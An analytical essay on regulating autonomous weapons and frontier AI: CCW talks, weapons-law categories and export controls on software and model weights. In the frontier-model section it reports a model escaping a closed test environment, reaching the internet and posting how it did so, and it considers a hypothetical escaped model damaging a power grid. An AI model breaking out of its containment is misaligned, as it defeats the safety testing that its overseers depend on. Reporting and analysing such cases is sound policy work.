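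A year later the CCW's expert group did agree on a working characterisation. Its December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes one or more weapons integrated with other technology into a system that can find, choose and attack a target without human intervention. On 4 September 2026, shortly before the group adopted its final version, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said that the words "is capable of" govern the whole passage, according to a United Nations transcript. The group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a system's primary function or the purpose of its design.

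This choice avoids a loophole in older CCW protocols. The protocol on incendiary weapons covers only those "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people. According to the February 2026 Lieber Institute article on the CCW, states have long argued about munitions that burn people but were not designed mainly for that purpose.

The characterisation makes an exception for a "specific group of targets", which the chair explained as targets chosen by the people planning or carrying out the attack. Suppose a pilot sees four trucks and orders a drone with vehicle-recognition software to attack that convoy. Jamming then cuts the radio link, and the drone picks the truck in front. The pilot chose the group, so this does not make the drone an autonomous weapon. If the pilot instead marks a five-kilometre square on a map and the drone attacks any military truck it finds there, it counts as an autonomous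 weapon because the software decides which objects to attack. On the chair's reading, a drone that can do both is an autonomous weapon even when the pilot chooses every target.

A capability test also has a weakness when the capability is software. A manufacturer could sell the drone with only the convoy mode and add the map mode later in an update. The buyer would then own an autonomous weapon without acquiring any new hardware.

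### Banning some systems and regulating the rest

Few governments want to ban everything that fits this description. Most supporters of new rules favour a two-tier approach, which Switzerland summed up in September as "clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulations of others" (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript).

The expert group and the ICRC disagree about what belongs in the first tier. The expert group's 2023 report ruled out autonomous weapons that armies could not use in compliance with IHL, but existing law already forbids those. The ICRC would also ban the use of autonomous weapons to target people directly. An army could still let a missile battery fire by itself at incoming rockets, but it could not send an autonomous drone to hunt for soldiers. In the second tier, the ICRC would limit the types of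 target a weapon may attack and where and how long it may operate, and would require human supervision.

A ban on targeting people would presumably depend on what the software searches for. A drone that looks for trucks would then fall into the regulated tier, even if it kills the drivers. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) raises the more general concern that the user of an autonomous weapon often does not know who or what it will strike, or when and where. Without that information, a commander will struggle to judge whether an attack is proportionate. The two tiers are meant to limit the weapon's possible targets to those the commander can foresee.

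### What governments want, and why

The week after the expert group finished, states met to prepare for the CCW's review conference, which takes place every five years. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatically generated transcript, records most of the main positions.

Austria wanted a treaty because, without common rules, each country would interpret existing law in its own way and so weaken it. It argued that another round of discussion would not settle the remaining disputes. South Africa also asked for a negotiating mandate after more than a decade of talks. Panama doubted that an expert group without such a mandate was worth keeping, and suggested cutting its meetings from ten days a year to five. According to Jurist, many treaty supporters also argue that the drafters of existing law did not have automated targeting decisions in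 mind.

Russia replied that international humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI and that it had heard no convincing argument for further limits. It accepted that humans must control these weapons but wanted each state to decide how. It also said that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that attacks cause. Some may, since a machine does not shoot out of fear or revenge. But this is a weak argument against regulation, because a rule requiring thorough tests would still allow an army to use a weapon that passes them.

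Russia's confidence in existing law is also selective. Two months earlier, at the UN talks on cyber operations, it had argued that existing law did not fully cover digital technology. The United States was more consistent, since it opposed new binding rules in both forums.

The American delegation praised the characterisation and the group's work on human judgement. It wanted the experts to spend several more years clarifying how existing rules apply, with subgroups on technical questions and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Türkiye said the work should not lead to a binding instrument. It is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it put on record that the word "must" in the report only restated duties that each state already had. India asked for more time and warned against stigmatising a technology.

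Other governments took positions in between. France was willing to negotiate but would accept any mandate that had consensus. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument and was open to combining it with political commitments. China supported developing rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. Japan and South Korea stressed keeping the major powers involved. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) argues that a "ban or bust" debate hides how much states may already agree on. The September report partly supports this view, but states did not agree on whether the rules should be binding.

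### The argument from blinding lasers

Campaigners have cited Protocol IV since the talks began. Mines Action Canada's *Lessons from Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons* (2014) presents it as proof that the CCW can ban a weapon before anyone uses it, and that such a ban need not hold back the underlying technology. Armies kept their laser rangefinders, and they could likewise keep robots that do not choose human targets. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* (2015) adds that states disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited blinding lasers but still saw the value of a clear new rule. It also compares the fear that blinding lasers would spread with a warning from AI researchers that autonomous weapons could become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".

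Mines Action Canada's memo overstates the precedent. It claims that Protocol IV halted the American programme, but the Pentagon had changed its policy before the conference opened and ended its main laser project eight days before delegates adopted the text. The memo also says that delegates put military considerations aside, but they exempted the lasers that armies valued most.

Critics think autonomous weapons are too different from blinding lasers to compare. In *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015), the law professor Rebecca Crootof pointed out that armies already had autonomous weapons and found them useful. Protocol IV also prohibits lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, whereas an autonomous weapon may kill with the same warhead as a piloted one, so the objection is to how the target was chosen and whether a person chose it. Human Rights Watch accepted that the weapons differed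 in many ways but thought the greater danger of autonomous weapons strengthened the case for an early ban.

Greater danger is a good reason to want a ban, but it does not make governments more likely to agree to one. The analogy is useful for drafting, because Protocol IV shows that negotiators can prohibit one use of a valuable technology without prohibiting the technology itself. Its timing is harder to copy. In 2015 Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet. By August 2026 the ICRC was calling them a reality that was spreading fast. However, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that activists knew of only some instances in conflict zones and no widespread deployment.

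### From the September report to the November conference

The expert group had a mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". It met for thirty days over three years. On the last Thursday, the chair circulated a revised draft from which he had removed a paragraph. Some delegations would not accept the word "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and he feared that replacing it with "should" would weaken duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Austria said that the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things.

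The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. Besides the characterisation, the report affirms that IHL applies, calls for control and human judgement over the use of these weapons, and sets out measures on risk and accountability. France said several subjects still needed work, including legal reviews of modified systems and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission. Panama regretted the absence of ethical considerations and practical guidance on human control. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. The report recommends that the review conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

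That autumn the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons with 163 votes in favour, more than the number of parties to the CCW. Such resolutions do not bind states, and the vote did not change the CCW's rules.

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia had used a similar objection in November 2024 to force the CCW's annual meeting into an informal mode (Varella, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, 2024). Once the 2026 conference got going, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

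Løvold describes how the proposal shrank:

| When | Wording under discussion | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | Nothing yet |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Agreement on the main terms |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify existing law, with new rules "where appropriate" | A clear promise of new rules |
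| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, at first with "the presumption of a protocol" | The commitment to a protocol, and then the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any mention of binding provisions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument | "Negotiate", "prohibitions" and "restrictions" |

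Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions to accept any negotiations. It is less clear which words the United States opposed. Løvold says both countries gradually weakened the text, and Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms. The decisive meetings were closed, so parts of this account depend on what delegates said in the corridors. Løvold's newsletter also belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group whose founder criticised the result.

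Delegates approved a draft final document under which the expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward, but the ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Earlier mandates suggest that both were partly right. In 2021 the parties told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "elements of an instrument", and in 2026 for the instrument itself. The task has become more definite each time, but the 2026 mandate uses the same verb as the 2021 one, "elaborate".

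The word "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty. A 2019 General Assembly resolution, sponsored by Russia, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention, which became the UN Convention against Cybercrime. That committee knew it was writing a convention, but the CCW's experts do not know what kind of document they are writing, and any party can refuse to make it binding in 2028.

### Consensus, definition or military value?

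Disagreement over the definition is the weakest of the three explanations. If it had been the main obstacle, the September agreement should have made negotiations much easier in November. The United States welcomed the new characterisation, which it said had "long eluded" the group, but still opposed a treaty mandate. Definitions will matter again if states negotiate which systems to ban, because "capable of" is far too broad for a complete prohibition.

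Because the CCW decides by consensus, a minority of states could stop the proposal. A majority vote would probably have produced a mandate, since 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the CCW also adopted Protocol IV by consensus, after the United States had stopped opposing it, so the rule alone doesn't explain why a government would want to block a proposal.

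Military value best explains why autonomous weapons still have no category of their own. In 1995 the Pentagon could find no need for a weapon designed to blind people. But Russia speaks openly of the advantages of autonomous weapons, and a drone that can finish its attack after losing its radio link is valuable to any army that faces jamming. Military value does not determine every government's position, though. China also has a strong interest in military AI, yet Løvold does not name it among the states that weakened the text. Russia's quarrels over observers and its reported lack of instructions also suggest that it is more generally unwilling to negotiate in this forum.

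### Routes outside the CCW

One remaining option within the convention is Article 8, which Panama suggested looking at. It lets a majority call a conference on a new protocol, but that conference would probably also decide by consensus unless its members were willing to break with the practice.

A group of governments could instead start a separate process, as Norway did for cluster munitions, or ask the General Assembly to open negotiations by majority vote. The 163 votes in the First Committee show interest in the Assembly, but a government that votes for a resolution may not want a treaty without the major powers. South Africa, one of the firmest supporters of negotiations, warned in September against moving them to another forum. India and South Korea feared that several forums would produce competing rules.

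Voluntary agreements have also become harder to reach. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a set of principles at the 2024 summit on responsible military AI in Seoul. At the next summit, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the agreement on putting such ideas into practice, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that the United States also stayed away from a UN exchange on military AI in June 2026.

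A separate treaty could include the ban on targeting people that Russia and the United States would block in the CCW. Its members could write clear rules for their own armies and refuse to buy or export prohibited systems. But it would probably be easier to leave than the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Many parties to that convention have destroyed their stocks and would have to replace them, while a government that had only disabled a targeting mode on its drones could restore it with a software update.

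## Does a frontier AI model fit any existing weapons category?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies sell access to such models for writing software, reading contracts and planning experiments, and since 2026 the best of them have also been able to break into well-defended computers. No existing weapons category covers a frontier model that a company merely owns or sells access to. But if an armed force adapts the same model for an attack, it can become part of a weapon under existing rules.

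### What the newest models can do

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model could, without human help, find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Krishnan (2026), in *Anthropic’s Nuclear Bomb*, reports that it turned known flaws into working attacks 72.4 per cent of the time, and that engineers with no security training could ask for an attack in the evening and have one by morning. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that a British government institute that tests AI models independently called its hacking ability a "step up" from other frontier models. Anthropic gave access to about fifty companies and other organisations so that they could repair important software first.

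In June, Anthropic released a successor as one model in two configurations (Anthropic, 2026). Fable 5, which anyone can use, has safeguards that pass risky requests to a weaker model. Mythos 5, which is for vetted users, lacks some of those safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), people could misuse the model's hacking skills to cause serious damage if it had no safeguards. The November versions are also one model with two sets of safeguards, and Anthropic invites organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for the less restricted one (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

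Anthropic was less worried about help with biological and chemical weapons. For Mythos Preview, it rated the risk of a catastrophe from known kinds of these weapons "very low but not negligible". It thought the risk from new kinds would stay low even after a general release, though with substantial uncertainty. Harmful and peaceful requests in this field are hard to tell apart. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent because they were stopping harmless work, but kept barring virology and toxicology.

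A model may also act outside human control. Before letting its staff use Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking that the model would not damage the company's own systems, which it had never done before. The model was the best-behaved Anthropic had trained by nearly every measure. Yet Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned behaviour (conduct its developers did not want) as higher than for earlier models, though still very low, because a more capable model can do more harm on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* describes one such episode, in which the model got out of a closed test environment, connected to the internet and posted details of how it had done so.

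### Weapon or means of warfare?

Suppose a company has trained a model with all these abilities. Its weights, the learned numbers that make it work, are stored on the company's servers. Customers use the model for programming and research, and no armed force has used it.

The US Army's definition of a weapon system requires a "direct injuring or damaging effect", which a model stored as numbers on a server does not have. McClelland's wider definition of a means of warfare includes equipment with a direct impact on a force's offensive capability, but the company that developed the model has no military force. The test for blinding lasers depends on the makers' intent, meaning what they "specifically designed" a device to do. Goldstein writes that Mythos developed its hacking ability without any direction from Anthropic's engineers, so a similar test would not cover it.

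A frontier model would more easily meet a test based on capability. The CCW's experts chose such a test for autonomous weapons in 2026, but their characterisation starts from a weapon integrated with other technology, so lawyers cannot use it to decide whether a model is a weapon.

The *Tallinn Manual* comes closer, because under its definition harmful use alone can make code a weapon. If a saboteur asks the model to write a program that wrecks a power station's turbines, the program is a cyber weapon and the model is more like the workshop that made it. But the saboteur could instead let the model run the break-in, choosing each step and sending the command that destroys the turbines. By the reasoning Buchan applies to Iron Dome, the model would then be a link in an unbroken chain, and so part of a cyber weapon during that operation. If the model only copied documents, as Claude Code did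 in the 2025 spying campaign, the manual's definition would not apply.

Buchan notes that Article 36 is one of the few IHL rules that apply in peacetime, so it could cover a model that nobody has used yet. But its duty to review new weapons falls on states, not companies, and it does not bind the United States, where Anthropic is based.

### Biological and chemical weapons

A frontier AI model is neither a biological agent nor a toxic chemical. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) also cover equipment designed for using such substances as weapons, but developers don't design frontier models for that purpose. The general purpose criterion doesn't help much either, because it relies partly on whether the quantity of a substance fits a peaceful purpose. A waterworks director would struggle to justify holding 300 tonnes of chlorine, but the number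 of copies of a model is little evidence of its purpose, since a single copy can support a whole country's hospitals or help someone poison people.

The bans on assisting others are more relevant, and the two conventions word them differently. Article III of the BWC forbids its parties "in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" any state, group of states or international organisation to make or acquire the banned items. That clause does not mention private individuals. Article I of the CWC forbids assisting "anyone", so a government that used a model to help a terrorist cell make a nerve agent would clearly violate that article.

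These bans are much harder to apply to a company whose product happens to help a poisoner. The conventions bind states, and a state is not normally responsible for what a private company does unless it directs or controls the company. Both conventions do require parties to prohibit banned activities on their territory, so an engineer who knowingly helped the poisoner should face criminal charges at home. But a company that sells a general-purpose model knows only that some unidentified customer may misuse it. Makers of fermenters and laboratory glassware know that too, and nobody treats an ordinary sale of glassware as assistance. Both conventions also protect scientific exchange for peaceful purposes. Reading "assist" broadly enough to cover a model that mostly helps people develop medicines would conflict with that protection.

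Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every UN member, including those outside the weapons treaties, to help keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors such as terrorist groups. States must not give "any form of support" to non-state actors trying to obtain these weapons, must make it a crime for such actors to obtain them or for others to help, and must control "related materials".

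Of existing law, the resolution's definition of related materials comes closest to covering a model that a company merely owns. It includes technology that people could use to design or produce the weapons, whatever its owner intends. A model that gives real help with a pathogen fits that description. But the technology must also be covered by a relevant treaty or multilateral arrangement, or be on a national control list, so coverage depends on governments deciding which technologies are dangerous enough to list. The resolution also doesn't cover cyber weapons, so it doesn't apply to the cyber abilities that led Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview.

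### Weapons of mass destruction

The 1948 definition includes later inventions, but only if they are weapons "comparable in destructive effect" to the ones it names. A frontier model that a company merely owns doesn't qualify because it is not a weapon.

The comparison with nuclear weapons also fails, at least on present evidence. Krishnan, whose title calls Mythos a nuclear bomb, concedes that no zero-day exploit has killed people on the scale of a nuclear weapon. A comparison with chemical weapons would be easier for a lawyer to defend, since a cyber attack that used the model to cut off power to several hospitals might kill as many people as the chlorine attack on Douma did. But that argument would cover only one operation, and the same model would have produced millions of harmless results that week.

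The Outer Space Treaty offers a way to test whether it makes sense to call a frontier model a weapon of mass destruction. The treaty bans such weapons from orbit and makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. If a frontier model were such a weapon, a company that ran one on an orbiting computer would put its government in breach, even if customers used it only to translate letters. The company could still lawfully run the same model in a data centre on the ground.

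| Category | What the unused model satisfies | What is missing | After adaptation for an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon or means of warfare | May add to an army's capability if the army acquires it | Direct harm, or a link to an armed force | Usually a means of warfare |
| Cyber weapon (*Tallinn Manual*) | It is code | Harmful use, design or intention | Part of a weapon if it directs the damage |
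| Biological or chemical weapon | May help someone make one | It is not an agent, chemical or delivery device | The weapons programme is illegal, but the model is still a tool |
| Related material (Resolution 1540) | Technology usable for design or production | A listing or a treaty that covers it | No change, unless a state lists it |
| Weapon of mass destruction (1948) | Developed after 1948 | A weapon with comparable destructive effect | Depends on the destruction, with no example so far |

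### The same model in a military operation

Suppose a navy buys access to a company's frontier AI model and asks it to look for flaws in the software on its ships. The model is then an office tool, or at most a defensive one. Later, during a war, naval engineers connect it to hacking software, give it a copy of an enemy port's control system, and instruct it to disable the pumps that refuel warships.

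The navy now has a means of warfare on almost any reading, and if the model is meant to destroy the pumps, it is part of a weapon. The engineers changed the model's instructions, its tools and the networks it could reach, but its weights may be unchanged. As Gupta and Reddie (2026) write in *The LLM Mirage*, a model's architecture and training do not make it a weapon, but people can turn it into one by developing, modifying or deploying it to produce military effects.

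A legal reviewer would therefore have to examine the whole system, because the weights alone would not show how often an attack spreads beyond its target. Suppose the navy rehearses the attack 200 times on a simulated network, and in ten runs the model spreads from the port to the city's water company, which uses the same supplier. This 5 per cent rate does not make the system an indiscriminate weapon, because it usually stays where the navy sends it. But the reviewer could insist on a technical barrier between the two networks, and the commander would have to count the possible loss of water when judging whether the attack was proportionate.

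Some current limits on such uses come from suppliers. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) describes how a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic became a public fight in February 2026 over who sets the legal and ethical limits for AI in warfare. The Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk" the following month, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. A contract term can keep a model out of a targeting system even where the law would allow its use. An army can avoid that term by changing suppliers, but it would still be bound by its treaties.

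### Possession, release and loss of control

CNAS, a security research group in Washington, pointed out in 2022 that arms control can work at different stages. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts access to the technology behind nuclear weapons. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions forbid making or stockpiling the weapons but don't restrict the underlying technology. Other agreements limit how many weapons a country may have, or how it may use them in war. IHL's general rules apply almost entirely to the use of weapons, but much of the danger from a frontier model arises before that stage.

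Simply possessing a model can be dangerous because others may steal it. At least one group has already gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. If a foreign intelligence service stole a shell filled with nerve agent, its government would immediately be in breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the service instead copied a model's weights, it would have a tool for attacking thousands of networks without having broken any weapons treaty, and international humanitarian law would not apply unless there was an armed conflict.

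Publishing the weights would be harder to undo. If a company published them and a criminal gang used the model to attack hospitals in another country, the gang would have committed crimes under national law. The victim country could argue that the company's government had breached its duty not to let people use its territory to harm other states. But governments disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace. It is also unclear whether a government breaches it by allowing a release when nobody yet knows who the attacker or the victim will be.

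Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview voluntarily, and stated that even its own safety policy had not required it to. Another developer with the same results could lawfully have released its model. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that laboratories can now alter global security faster than states can write rules, partly by deciding what to release. In June 2026 the US government took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, though no weapons treaty required it to.

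Loss of control fits the existing categories worst of all. International humanitarian law (IHL) defines attacks as acts of violence "against the adversary", and a model that escapes from a test and damages a power grid has no adversary. No commander ordered the damage, and possibly no state intended it. The victims could sue the developer, but IHL would treat the event much like an industrial accident, even though an attack could cause the same blackout.

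### Would general international law be enough?

Just Security's *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty*, written before Mythos, rejects the suggestion that AI is a weapon and that states should regulate it as one. It points out that AI has many uses, good and bad, and that international law already applies to each of them. States must not interfere in another country's elections, for example, whether with AI or by other means. The article does not rule out a treaty, but it argues that states should first work out what existing law requires, because negotiations are slow, technology may outpace the text, and seeking consensus might weaken rules that already bind everyone.

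The first half of this argument holds up well against the tests above, but the second half is weaker. General rules mostly govern how states treat one another, and they barely address whether a company should publish model weights or how well it must guard them. States have also had a long time to clarify how the law applies to cyber operations, and they still disagree about whether wiping a company's computers is an attack. A similar process for AI could take a decade.

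Harold Koh, a former chief lawyer at the State Department, and Beatrice Walton argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026) that technology leaders' warnings about AI require urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. One can agree without calling AI a weapon. Treaties on the safety of civil aviation and nuclear power stations don't treat airliners or reactors as weapons, though people could use either to kill thousands.

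### Is Mythos comparable to a strategic weapon?

Krishnan and Goldstein think the newest models have changed the balance of power. Krishnan compares Mythos to the atomic bomb because nuclear weapons let a state threaten an enemy it had not defeated in battle, and he expects Mythos to give nearly anyone a power to coerce that only the strongest governments used to have. Defenders have to find and fix every flaw, because an attacker needs only one, and when he wrote, fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws Mythos had found had been repaired. Goldstein calls the model's ability potentially the most destructive cyberweapon in history and expects efforts to contain it to fail.

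The best reply comes from the history of cyber operations. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) defines a strategic cyber weapon as one that can do lasting harm to a state's vital interests, quickly and reliably enough to change what its government decides, and concludes that no cyber capability had met this standard on its own. Russia attacked Ukraine's communications and energy systems in 2022, but Ukraine recovered quickly. Part of Caracas's power supply failed as American forces entered Venezuela, but the operation still depended on troops. An attacker who gains speed, intensity or control also usually loses some of the other two. Nuclear weapons frighten enemies who know about them, but a government that reveals a cyber weapon to frighten an enemy helps the enemy block it.

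Bahrami and colleagues nonetheless believe AI is removing these limits, and Mythos gives some support for their view. A state that announces an exploit loses it when the enemy installs an update, but one that announces a model capable of finding hundreds more reveals much less and can replace each exploit it loses. That would make cyber threats more credible and campaigns easier to sustain. The problem of control would remain, because having such a model would not by itself enable a commander to predict what will happen when the code reaches an unfamiliar network.

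The nuclear comparison is also a poor guide to what the law should do. Defenders use the same model to find and repair flaws, a use that has no real parallel for a warhead. If Goldstein is right that containment will fail, a ban on possession modelled on nuclear or chemical arms control would be very hard to enforce. Krishnan himself asks for faster software repairs, compulsory sharing of information about flaws, and an American official with authority to coordinate the response. He does not propose a new weapons category.

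### Should the law look at effects?

Gupta and Reddie propose treating an AI system as weaponised if somebody intentionally uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm or to gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or if it has an "objective immediate capability" to do so. Their definition also includes systems that substantially reduce the skill, time or resources an attacker needs. A model that can design new pathogens would qualify whatever its developer intended, but the definition would exclude a crop-monitoring model that needs extensive retraining before it can recognise military targets.

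This approach has the advantage of covering small systems, which a category limited to frontier models would exclude. Ukraine's army uses modest computers to run models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, and these can matter more in battle than a chatbot that cost billions to train.

Gupta and Reddie present their definition as an application of IHL, which is largely true of the part that covers actual use, but their capability test goes further than IHL does. IHL assesses a weapon by what it will do in its normal or expected use, and the expected use of a general-purpose model is overwhelmingly peaceful. Under their test, the copy of Mythos that a browser company uses to repair its own software would be a weaponised system, because the same copy could attack other people's browsers. Their reference to asymmetric advantage is broader still. They apply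 it to intelligence analysis and logistics, so an army that used a model to deliver spare parts faster than its enemy might have weaponised it.

Narrowing the definition to a few severe capabilities would exclude the spare parts but not the browser company. The definition would also have to specify what evaluators should test. Fable refuses many requests that Mythos accepts, so a test of the two products would give different results, but a thief who stole the weights of either would have the same model.

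## What happened when export controls were applied to software and AI models?

For decades, governments have put software into weapons-related categories through export controls rather than the law of war. Export controls are national rules that require a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Each government keeps lists of what it controls, usually one for military equipment and another for dual-use items. Security Council Resolution 1540 refers to these national control lists. Officials can decide which foreigners receive a listed item, but a company may still own and use it, and an army may still fight with it.

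American controls on encryption and an international control on hacking tools were both much broader than necessary, and governments later narrowed them. In June 2026 the United States issued an order under export control law against two AI models. It withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on whether letting a foreigner use a model counts as exporting it.

Much of the coordination between countries on export controls happens in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its 42 members include the United States, Russia, Japan and most of Europe, but not China or Israel. It began in 1996 as the successor to a Cold War committee that had kept Western technology from the Soviet bloc. Members agree by consensus on a munitions list and a dual-use list. The lists have legal force in a country only once its government writes them into law, and each government decides which licences to grant.

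### Encryption as a munition

The US Munitions List, which covers weapons such as tanks and missiles, also covered most encryption software until the end of 1996. American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages, so the government generally let companies export only weak versions with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In August 1995, a French student, Damien Doligez, used about 120 workstations to break one message from the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days. The version sold to Americans had 128-bit keys, which have about 300 trillion trillion times as many possible values.

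The State Department also had trouble saying exactly what the munition was. In 1994 it let an engineer, Philip Karn, export a book containing printed encryption source code, but not a floppy disk containing the same code. Federal investigators spent about three years investigating Philip Zimmermann, whose free encryption program PGP had spread abroad over the internet, and closed the case in January 1996 without charges. His supporters later exported a newer version legally by printing the code on paper, which volunteers in Europe scanned.

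In November 1996 President Clinton ordered commercial encryption moved to the dual-use list, and in January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed companies to export most retail encryption products of any key length after a single technical review. American companies had complained that foreign competitors were already selling strong encryption, and online shops needed it. Officials moved encryption to the new list because they had changed their minds about how much the control was worth, although the underlying mathematics was the same.

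The courts never fully settled whether the government could use export controls to restrict code. Hoefer (2026) writes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the disputes of the 1990s established that it could, and officials have broadly acted that way since. But a federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. The court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing took place.

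In 2015, after the policy had ended, researchers found that many websites, including American ones, still accepted the weak keys, and that an attacker could trick a visitor's browser into using one.

### The 2013 entry on intrusion software

In December 2013 Wassenaar's members added an entry on "intrusion software" to the dual-use list. European companies had been selling spyware to governments, such as Bahrain's, that used it against dissidents, and Britain wanted a way to stop such sales. The definition covers software designed to avoid detection by a computer's monitoring tools or to defeat its defences, if it also extracts or alters data or makes a program run instructions from outside.

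The drafters controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the "technology" (technical know-how) for developing it. They did not control the software itself because they knew that security researchers constantly exchange malicious code to study it.

The reference to technology caused most of the problems. Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's router and writes a short program to prove it. The program gets past the router's defences and makes it run instructions from outside, so it fits the definition. The researcher could send the program freely, but might need a licence to send the e-mail explaining how it works, which the German company needs to fix the router. A company with security staff in three countries could need licences for them to talk to one another.

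When the Commerce Department proposed an American version in May 2015, it received more than 250 comments, most of them hostile, and never adopted the draft. The same year, Hewlett-Packard stopped sponsoring a hacking contest in Tokyo because of Japan's version of the rules.

In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". They also narrowed the entry on operating tools to cover only tools for command and control. The exemption works somewhat like the general purpose criterion in the chemical weapons treaty, because whether an explanation of a flaw needs a licence can depend on why someone sends it. The United States did not bring its own version into force until March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

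The entry gave governments a way to act against spyware sellers. In 2016 Italy withdrew the general export licence of Hacking Team, a Milan company whose customers had included several repressive governments. But companies continued to sell spyware, some of them from countries outside the arrangement, such as Israel.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2020, the Commerce Department placed its first controls on a narrow kind of AI software, programs for training neural networks to find objects in satellite images. Its next attempt, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was far broader. It restricted advanced chips and added a control on the weights of certain advanced AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the department's dual-use controls, published the framework five days before President Biden left office.

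The new entry, 4E091, applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need to run nonstop for almost four months to do that much work.

The rule covered only closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. Once a company has published a model's weights, no licence can restrict who downloads them. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open ones, because foreigners could download an open model that was at least as good.

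The control applied mainly to companies that moved their model weights to a foreign data centre or gave them to a foreign partner. It would not have affected ordinary customers abroad, who send questions to a model and never receive its weights.

BIS never enforced the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, BIS told its officials to ignore it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The Trump administration said the rule would have stifled innovation. The May announcement is usually called the rescission, but BIS did not formally delete the entry on model weights until November 2026, so in June 2026 American law still contained a category for frontier models that the government had promised not to use.

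### The letter of 12 June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. The scheme was voluntary, and HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the order expressly created no licensing requirement. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. Three days after that, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could access either model.

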